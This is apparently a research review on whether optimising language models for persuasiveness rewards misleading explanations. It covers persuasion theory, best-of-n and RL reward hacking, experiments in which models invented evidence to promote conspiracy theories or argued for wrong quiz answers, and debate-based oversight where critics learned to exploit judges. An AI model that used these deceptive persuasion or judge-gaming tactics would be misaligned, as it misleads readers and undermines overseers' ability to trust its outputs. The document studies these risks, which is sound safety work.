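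If all four hold, optimising the score will produce misleading explanations. How often depends on how common and how persuasive misleading explanations are compared with honest ones. A developer can read the training code to check whether the score depends on truth and whether the objective includes anything besides the score. It is harder to establish how readers respond to misleading explanations and whether training leads the model to produce them.

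The rewards described earlier fit the first premise, including the one that Cheng and You give to a writer that knows the true state of the world. Although these rewards count only belief, they will still favour the truth if readers believe true claims more readily than false ones. How far this protects readers depends on how well they judge what they read, so it helps to start with a reader who makes no mistakes.

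### Persuading a perfectly rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run. The law requires him to report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

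As with the seller's product test described earlier, his best design points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Convicted | Acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants although she knows that only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor has not lied or hidden anything. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases, but with no investigation she would have acquitted everyone and also been right in 70. The investigation therefore gained the prosecutor 60 convictions without increasing the number of correct verdicts. An investigation that always found the truth would have made all 100 verdicts right but given him only 30 convictions.

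The same thing happens at any starting chance of guilt $\mu$ below one half. Under the best design, the judge convicts a share $2\mu$ of defendants, half of them innocent. A share $1 - \mu$ of the verdicts are right, the same as if the judge had acquitted everyone.

However, the judge's beliefs do become more accurate, with the average squared error of her estimates falling from 0.21 to 0.15, because she is now certain about the 40 people she acquits. A researcher who tested only her beliefs would conclude that the investigation had informed her, even though her verdicts had not improved.

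The example also shows that whether a writer can gain by persuading a rational reader depends on how the writer is rewarded. As in the product test, the judge's belief stays at 30% on average if it was correct to begin with. A prosecutor paid by the average shift in her belief would therefore earn nothing, however he investigated. He gains only because his payoff jumps when her belief reaches 50%. Rewards for clicks, donations or accepted answers jump in the same way. If a writer causes a large average shift in readers' beliefs, those readers either started with mistaken beliefs or did not update rationally.

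Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating would get the prosecutor more convictions than this one. Even a prosecutor who was free to lie could not get a rational judge to convict more than 60% of the time, because she would know his strategy and discount what he told her. Lying helps only when readers don't know how the writer chose the words. Someone reading a chatbot's explanation usually doesn't know how many drafts the system discarded or what score it used to choose among them.

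### When scepticism forces disclosure

Economists have also found conditions under which self-interested persuaders reveal everything. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman can hide facts about a product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check. The buyer's best policy is to assume that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman reached a similar result in the same year.

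Suppose products have quality grades from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each seller can prove its grade or stay silent. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect a grade of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would prove theirs. Buyers would then expect a grade of 2 from the silent sellers, so sellers with a 3 would prove theirs too. That would lower the expected grade to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers with a 1 would have nothing to gain by proving their grade, so buyers could infer that a silent seller has a 1.

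If readers treated every omission as bad news, leaving out an awkward fact would lower an explanation's score, and optimisation would favour complete explanations. This is a serious objection to the claim that misleading texts can persuade as well as honest ones.

But Milgrom's result requires communication to take no time or effort and buyers to notice when the salesman withholds something. Neither condition fits an ordinary explanation very well, because reading takes time and a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell what is missing. A shopper would be suspicious of a nutrition label with a blank space next to "salt", but probably wouldn't notice that an advertisement never mentioned salt.

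Disclosure is also incomplete when readers don't know whether the writer has the information. Suppose half the sellers have never had their product graded. Buyers can't tell these sellers from those hiding a bad grade, so they expect a silent seller's product to average about 2.6. Sellers with a 3 or more still prove it, but those with a 1 or 2 do better by staying silent. The same problem often arises with a language model, because a reader can't tell whether it left out a counterargument or never found one.

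Finally, Milgrom's salesman cannot lie. A language model can invent a study, and the reader may have no practical way to check it.

### False stories that fit true facts

Readers who have all the facts can still be misled by someone else's interpretation of them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who cannot change the data but can propose a story to explain it. Readers accept that story if it makes the known facts more likely than their own story does.

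In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The entrepreneur actually has the same chance of success, $\theta$, every time. The investor starts out believing that every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After seeing the record, the investor should put the next company's chance of success at 4/7, or 57%. The entrepreneur's promoter says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies matter. If the investor accepts this, the estimate rises to 4/5, or 80%.

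The false story also fits the record better. The probabilities of the observed sequence under the true account and under the promoter's story are

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\theta^3\,d\theta = \frac{1}{60} \approx 1.7\%, \qquad \int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2 d\theta \int_0^1 \theta^3 d\theta = \frac{1}{12} \approx 8.3\%.$$

In the true account, the failures and successes came in that order by chance, while the false story gives the order a cause. An investor who accepts the explanation that fits better will therefore choose the false one.

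The promoter's story fits the results better than the true account even after allowing for the promoter having placed the break after seeing them. Averaging over all four possible places for a single break gives a probability of 3.8%, more than twice that under the true account. The investor needs some other reason to doubt the story, such as knowing that entrepreneurs rarely change so abruptly.

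In this theory, readers do not accept every story. A story that explains the facts very well makes them unsurprising, so they give readers little reason to change their minds. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a broker trying to sell an investor a mutual fund that had high returns last year. The investor thinks 20% of mutual funds are good, and that good funds have high returns 75% of the time and bad ones 25% of the time. The investor therefore expects 35% of funds to have high returns, and puts the chance that this one is good at 43%.

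The broker would like to claim that only good funds have high returns, but the investor would reject this story. It implies that only 20% of funds would have had high returns, so it fits the data worse than the investor's own story. The broker does better by admitting that some bad funds also have high returns by luck. The most favourable story the investor will accept implies a 57% chance that the fund is good, above the 50% needed to invest. A trained persuader might learn to make similar concessions, which would make its explanations look more balanced.

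These results assume that readers can't come up with their own stories and don't discount stories from biased sources. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that their main conclusions still hold when readers are more sceptical of biased sources.

In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) consider a much more demanding reader, who accepts a causal story only if the data rule out every rival. The persuader chooses which variables to mention, and the reader sees complete and accurate data on those variables. Suppose an MBA has no effect on pay, and people with MBAs earn more only because ability and social skills lead to both the degree and higher pay. A business school wants an employee to believe that the degree raises pay, so it draws attention to work experience.

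In the data, experience is unrelated to having an MBA in general but is correlated with it among people who earn the same. If the only variables are experience, pay and the MBA, the only causal explanation that fits this pattern is that experience and the MBA both raise pay. The employee reaches this conclusion, which is false, even though the data are true and the reasoning is correct.

The employer then tries to correct the mistake by pointing out that ability affects both education and pay. This fails because people with MBAs still earn more than equally able people without them. The employer also has to mention social skills, and in general a correction has to identify every common cause. Convincing the reader of a causal link often takes only one or two well-chosen variables, so a false belief can be much easier to create than to remove. Burkovskaya and Starkov also find that no selection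 of variables can make this reader mistake an effect for its cause.

The familiar explanation of how wings produce lift has a similar appeal, because it makes the faster air above the wing seem to follow from the curved top of many wings, and both facts are true. Theory therefore shows that misleading texts can persuade careful readers even when every fact in them is true. It doesn't show how often such texts are as persuasive as the best honest ones, which depends on the topic and the readers.

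### What selection finds

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning use computation to search for persuasive texts, so they could find misleading texts that persuade well even if such texts are hard to find. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) argues that producing persuasive messages takes computation, and that the amount required helps determine when and how people try to persuade one another. Whether the search favours misleading texts depends on how accuracy and persuasiveness are related among the texts that the model writes.

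Suppose a model writes many explanations of the same answer. Each has an accuracy and a persuasiveness score, and the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. On average, the explanation that best-of-n selection keeps scores $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected accuracy changes by

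$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = \rho\,\sigma_A\,m_n,$$

where $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation of accuracy. The value of $m_n$ is about 0.56 for 2 candidates, 1.63 for 12, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, choosing the highest-scoring of 12 explanations raises accuracy by about 8 points when the correlation between accuracy and the persuasiveness score is 0.5, and lowers it by about 8 when the correlation is −0.5. When the correlation is zero, accuracy stays the same on average. Adding candidates changes the size of the effect but not its direction, and going from 12 to 1,000 doubles it. A developer can estimate the correlation before optimising by fact-checking a sample of the model's explanations of the same answer and comparing the results with their scores.

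A second example shows the effect of selection when a text can persuade in two ways. Suppose the score is the sum of honest force, which comes from sound reasons, and misleading force, which comes from everything that would not survive scrutiny. If the two are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$, and the best of 12 texts scores about $1.63 \times 2.24 \approx 3.64$ points above average. This gain divides in proportion to the variances, 1 to 4, so about 0.73 points are honest and 2.91 are misleading. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same division for a proxy that equals the true goal plus independent noise.

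The text chosen for persuasiveness gives better reasons than the average candidate, but it is also much more misleading. If the developer cares only about how well the text persuades with good reasons, selection has helped, and this is not overoptimisation. But if persuading by misleading counts as being as harmful as persuading with good reasons is beneficial, the chosen text is worse than one picked at random, even with only two candidates.

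Honest force can also fall if the two kinds of force compete, for example when an invented statistic takes the space of a real reason. With the same standard deviations, selection lowers honest force whenever the correlation between the two is below −0.5. At −0.6, choosing the highest-scoring of 12 drafts lowers honest force by 0.20 and raises misleading force by 2.83. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that, with normal distributions, optimising the proxy still improves the goal if the goal varies more than the error. A developer could therefore protect honest force by starting from a model whose drafts differ more in the quality of their reasons than in how misleading they are.

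### When the best-scoring texts are unusual

Correlations among typical texts may not hold for the few that score highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this problem extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Optimising hard enough takes a system outside the range where the proxy was a good guide.

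Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for best-of-n selection that does not assume normal distributions. If $g$ is 1 for a misleading text and 0 for any other, the share of misleading texts changes by

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; U^{\,n-1}\big),$$

where $U$ is the share of the model's texts that score no higher than the one in question. Raising $U$ to a high power makes it close to zero for all but the best-scoring texts. As $n$ grows, the average score of misleading texts matters less, and what matters is how many of them are at the very top.

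Suppose 90% of a model's explanations are honest and score 5. Another 9% are misleading in ways that readers notice, and score 0. The last 1% mislead readers without their noticing, and score 9. The misleading explanations then score 0.9 on average, far below the honest ones' 5.

| Candidates | Chance that the chosen text is misleading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 12 | 11.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% |

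A developer who tested selection with two candidates would conclude that it removed most of the misleading explanations, but with 100 candidates, selection would usually pick a misleading one.

Calculations and experiments with other kinds of reward show similar reversals. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes the exact effect of selection for a small set of possible outputs with known true rewards. The average true reward was 0.31 before selection. As the number of candidates grew, selection with one proxy raised it to about 0.68 and then lowered it towards 0.10, while selection with another lowered it from the start. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) finds that, on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, selecting from large numbers of candidates lowers accuracy even though the proxy score is at its highest.

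Shapira and colleagues tested whether the direction of the change is predictable. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they had models write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of these prompts. Selecting from more candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. These reward models measure general preference, not persuasiveness, but the formula applies to any score.

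### What reinforcement learning adds

Best-of-n selection has a built-in limit, because it can make a text at most $n$ times as likely as before. If a model writes a certain kind of deceptive explanation once in a million attempts, choosing the best of 12 will show it to readers at most 12 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. With the KL penalty given earlier, the ideal policy is

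$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each extra point of score multiplies a text's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. If 10% of the starting model's texts are misleading and they score one point more than the honest ones, training raises the misleading share to 45% when $\beta$ is 0.5, and to 94% when $\beta$ is 0.2. If they scored one point less, the same training would nearly eliminate them.

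Real training approaches this ideal in many small steps, and each step changes which texts the model tries next. If slight exaggeration raises the reward, the model will exaggerate more often, and some of those drafts will include outright inventions. If the inventions score well, the model will write more of them. Best-of-n selection doesn't escalate in this way, because it always samples from the same starting model. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* finds a "rich-get-richer" effect in simulations, where later learning moves towards a high-reward action once the learner has come across it.

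In the earlier example, five rounds of choosing the best of 12 texts would add about 3.6 points of honest force and 14.6 of misleading force, if the whole range of texts moved up to the level of the chosen one after each round and kept the same spread. In practice, the texts would probably become more alike, so the gains would slow.

The starting model's behaviour still matters. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a behaviour is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the starting model shows it. If a model never writes misleading explanations, training has nothing to reinforce. But a large enough advantage in score can outweigh a small starting rate. A deceptive text that starts with a probability of one in a million will still come to dominate if it scores 5 points more than every other text and $\beta$ is 0.25, provided that training runs long enough to sample it.

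Training can also strengthen habits that the reward neither favours nor penalises. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers two ways of doing a task that earn the same reward, and finds that learning can strengthen the model's initial preference for one of them. If honest and misleading explanations were equally persuasive, a model that began by being mostly honest might become more so. The argument that optimising persuasiveness favours manipulation is therefore much stronger if misleading explanations score higher than honest ones, rather than equally well.

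### Whether anything counts against misleading texts

In practice, the training objective usually combines the persuasiveness score with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from the starting model. If developers have already trained the starting model to be honest, the penalty should preserve some of that honesty.

But the penalty depends on how unusual a text is, whether or not it is misleading. If the starting model misleads readers 10% of the time, a policy that always does so but otherwise writes in the same way has a KL divergence of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ from the starting model. A policy that always opens with a question would have the same divergence if the starting model did that 10% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the penalty subtracts 0.46 points from the score, so misleading readers is worthwhile if it gains more than that. A stronger penalty would discourage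 misleading readers, but it would discourage better honest explanations just as much.

A second source of restraint is that readers who discover an explanation misled them will trust the next one less. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to avoid misleading them. This restrains the model only if the reward includes those later reactions. A score that measures belief immediately after reading does not include them, and many readers never learn that they were misled.

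Developers can also penalise manipulation directly, which is the best answer to the argument because it makes the fourth premise false. Without such a penalty, the score does not distinguish good methods from bad ones. Wei and colleagues found that logical appeals and misrepresentation were both associated with larger shifts in a simulated juror's belief, and they point out that training on belief shift alone may favour whichever is easier to discover. A penalty discourages the methods it detects, but it also encourages a switch to methods it misses, such as listing only true facts that support one side.

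## Does the truth have an advantage?

The truth advantage is the hypothesis that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, given equal skill and effort. If it were true, rewarding persuasiveness would be much safer. There are theoretical arguments for and against it. Sceptical readers can force a speaker to disclose bad news, but a false story can fit the facts better than the true one. Experiments can test the hypothesis by having the same speaker argue for true and false claims and comparing how much people's beliefs shift.

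### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part. They then chatted, typically for five to ten minutes, with a model that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

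The prompt allowed the model to invent evidence for either side in every experiment except the third. The table shows how far belief moved toward the side the model argued, and how many of its supporting claims were false when it promoted a theory.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
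| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it moved people about as far toward the theories as away from them. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok were somewhat better at promoting the theories, and Gemini was better at arguing against them. Average belief change therefore shows no consistent advantage for the truth. The share of false claims was also a poor guide to harm, since Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok but raised belief the most.

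Large belief shifts were more common when the model argued for the truth, a difference the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it, and the fourth experiment showed the same pattern. Many people became a little more open to a theory when the model argued for it, while a smaller number gave it up almost entirely when the model argued against it. A reward equal to the average belief shift would score these results the same.

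The truth also had an advantage when Costello and colleagues measured what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. How much a score favours the truth could therefore depend on whether developers train the reward model on what people believe or on what they would post, although this experiment measured only stated intentions.

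People showed little sign of noticing that the model had misled them. In the first two experiments, they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory. But when all four experiments are pooled, arguments against the theories got higher ratings, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the belief shifts.

The damage was easy to reverse. After each conversation that promoted a theory, the researchers told the participant that the model might have used false information, and a second model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. But people who read a misleading explanation from a chatbot don't usually get an immediate correction or a warning.

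In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still argued against the theories about as effectively as before, but when it promoted them, belief rose by only 4.6 points. In 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it did not do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, promotion had 64% of its former effect. These figures suggest that a little over half of the drop in the effect of promotion came from weaker arguments, and the remainder from the model's failure to follow its instructions. The researchers call this experiment exploratory because they did not preregister it separately.

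### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Participants lose no money by believing a conspiracy theory, and people might be harder to mislead when they have money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for each successful persuasion. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

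| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argues for right answer | Persuader argues for wrong answer | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 68% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of questions on which the persuader must argue for the right answer to do more good than harm. Someone advised by a DeepSeek v3 that argued for the right answer 60% of the time would have done better alone.

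In the same experiment, Claude's arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points when they were truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when they were deceptive, compared with people who took the quiz alone. People chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. That gap doesn't show a large truth advantage, because most of them would have chosen the right answer without help.

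That comparison has its own bias, because people who are right 70% of the time have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If Claude's arguments never pushed anyone away from the answer it argued for, they corrected about 41% of the errors people would have made and turned about 22% of their right answers into wrong ones. By this measure the truth had an advantage, but it may have come from what people already knew rather than from better arguments.

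Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it supports. In their experiment with news headlines, 589 people rated how true each headline was from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. About half saw only "this is true" or "this is false", and the others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points.

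Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison was not preregistered, and the difference may arise partly because honest explanations could do little to change the ratings of people who were already right.

Ordinary requests for help can also produce misleading explanations. A student with the wrong answer to a problem might ask a chatbot to explain why it is right. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had models argue for the second-best answer to each of 500 common-sense questions. People rated how convincing the wrong answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings rose from 2.96 to 3.53 after they read GPT-4's explanations. The ratings rose by only 0.06 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. People also rated GPT-4's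 explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. The experiment didn't include explanations of right answers, so it can't show whether the truth would have done better, but it does show that people often failed to notice that the explanations were misleading.

### Adding an opponent

In all of these experiments, only the reader argued back during the conversation. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers while a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Each model can win only if the other loses. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

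The usual control is consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In the standard version, researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy resembles training a model to maximize a persuasiveness score, because one speaker earns a reward for winning agreement and nobody has a reason to expose its mistakes.

In the false explanation of the wing, for example, an opponent could challenge the claim that the two streams of air must meet again, and point out that a film of smoke flowing past a wing would settle it. The judge would then have to check one fact instead of learning aerodynamics.

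A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose a sound and a misleading explanation would be equally convincing without an opponent. The opponent finds the flaw in the misleading one with probability $f$, and the judge recognises that the flaw is real with probability $v$. Against the sound explanation, the opponent invents a flaw that the judge believes with probability $b$. The sound explanation then survives with probability $1-b$ and the misleading one with probability $1-fv$, so the opponent favours the truth only if

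$$fv > b.$$

If $f$ is 0.8, $v$ is 0.75 and $b$ is 0.2, sound explanations survive 80% of the time and misleading ones 40%, so training on the judge's verdicts would favour honesty. If the judge is worse at checking, so that $v$ falls to 0.25 and $b$ rises to 0.4, sound explanations survive 60% of the time and misleading ones 80%, and the opponent makes misleading explanations the better choice.

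### What judges do with a debate

In early experiments, short debates didn't help people answer hard questions about a long text. Results improved when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that debate brought model judges to 76% accuracy and human judges to 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without the text or a debate. Selecting debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate. Persuasiveness had the opposite effect in consultancy, where a single speaker argues without an opponent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

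One reason may be that a consultant can obscure the relevant evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this caused many of the judges' errors when people played the consultant. If a debater tried it, the opponent would have a strong incentive to quote the missing passage.

Much of debate's benefit might therefore come from giving the judge evidence rather than helping the judge evaluate it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, tested judges that were weaker than the debaters but could often see the same information. Debate beat consultancy, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had all the information. Also in 2024, Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to win debates about a hidden text made judges more accurate, but training consultants to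 persuade did not.

More recent experiments with people generally favour debate, though the effects are modest. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after a consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. They chose participants so that about half started with a mistaken general belief. Each person answered a question, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but barely changed with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. However, a person who dropped the mistaken belief and then guessed would be right 50% of the time, so about half of debate's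 gain could come from doubt rather than from recognising the truth. The percentages imply that 92 people read these debates, which is too few to rule out that the final 57.6% came from guessing.

In the same work, debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

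Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such differences. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and let the judge see the whole problem. One model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a critic could agree or disagree. In the control condition, the consultant also chose its own answer, because forcing it to defend wrong ones can make consultancy look worse than it is. Across five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three and made no difference in two. Where the critic helped, scores rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

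Two conditions separated the successful pairs from the others. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge checked the answer in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, which corresponds to a fall in $v$ in the calculation above. There were only five pairs, and the successful ones also contained the most capable models, so general ability might explain some of the pattern.

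### Training with an opponent

Debate that helps a judge at first might stop helping when models train to win it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on difficult maths problems. A model wrote solutions, and a weaker judge model voted eight times on whether to accept each answer. The model's reward was the share of votes that accepted it. In the debate version, a critic saw the solution and argued against it before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of votes that rejected the answer. The same model learned both roles. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

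Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. With a critic (debate), the judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed near that peak. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Some of the delay in exploiting the judge may reflect slower learning, because debate used a quarter of the learning rate, but that would not obviously explain the higher peak.

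Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length, and the judge rejected right and wrong solutions alike. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default result of debate training. They limited critiques to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. A critic told to confirm correct solutions still learned to attack them, because only attacks earned a reward.

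Other results from 2026 are less favourable. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, training raised accuracy in maths, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues used best-of-n selection instead of training and found that a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. Debate has therefore gone from a theoretical proposal to a training method that can work on maths problems if developers restrain the critic. Kenton and colleagues say the most important open question is how well debate performs when nobody can verify the answer.

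### What gives the truth an advantage

An opponent helps by supplying independent scrutiny, which a second speaker does not always provide. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the critic with a second consultant on the programming problems, the judge did not do as well as in debate. Discussion among similar judges can also favour falsehood. In panels of three copies of one model, Carro and colleagues found that a judge who was the only one to start with a correct general belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was the only one to start with a mistaken belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

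Readers also need something they can check. In the headline experiment, deceptive explanations for false headlines were 0.35 points less effective when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons given. People could sometimes notice the faulty logic from the text alone, but they couldn't check an invented fact that way. Judges can check more in maths and programming than in most explanations, so results in those fields probably overstate how well an opponent would protect someone reading about history or politics.

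What readers know also matters, including what they learn about the speaker. As the quiz went on, people became less likely to follow Claude's wrong answers, but no less likely to follow its right ones. People's overall agreement with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one. This protection requires the reader to already know some of the answers. Feeling knowledgeable is not enough, as Danry and colleagues found that people who rated their knowledge of a headline more highly were, if anything, more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation.

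Limits on what the speaker may claim can protect readers who know nothing about the subject. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, GPT-5.2 had the same permission to lie as the other three models, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it. Belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Developers can therefore build such limits into a capable model, although the other three mostly followed the instruction to mislead.

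A model that is required to make accurate statements can still mislead people. When GPT-4o was told to promote a theory and to be truthful, belief in the theory still rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Most of the statements in those conversations were true, but the theory they supported was usually false. To prevent this, a developer would have to check the conclusion as well as the facts, which is hardest when the developer relies on the explanation to judge the conclusion.

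## What happened when persuasiveness was optimised

Most of the models that promoted conspiracy theories were allowed to lie. Optimising a model to persuade could produce false claims even without that permission, because they help a text score well. Researchers have tested this by optimising models in this way and then counting the false claims.

### Selecting replies that change people's minds

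The largest test is Hackenburg and colleagues' study of British adults, published in *Science* in December 2025. Most of the 76,977 participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Each of them rated a policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group who had no such conversation.

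Hackenburg and colleagues optimised two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, in two ways. They used best-of-n selection, in which the reward model described earlier chose among 12 candidate replies at every turn. They also trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. Some people talked to a model with both changes and some to a model with neither, so the researchers could measure the effect of each.

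GPT-4o extracted every checkable claim from more than 91,000 conversations, 466,769 claims in all. To measure accuracy, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and any claim rated above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

| Change to the open models | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
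|---|---|---|
| Selection by the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |

Without either change, the open models moved opinion by 7.3 points. Selection made them almost a third more persuasive, but about one more claim in every 45 was inaccurate. The loss of accuracy was small, but it came from a reward model that had only learned to predict changes of opinion.

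Imitation made the models more accurate, perhaps because many of the conversations they could copy came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the small Llama model. Imitation did not make them more persuasive, and the reason is less clear. When someone changed their mind in a conversation, their openness may have mattered as much as the model's skill. The reward model avoided some of this problem because it compared possible replies to the same person.

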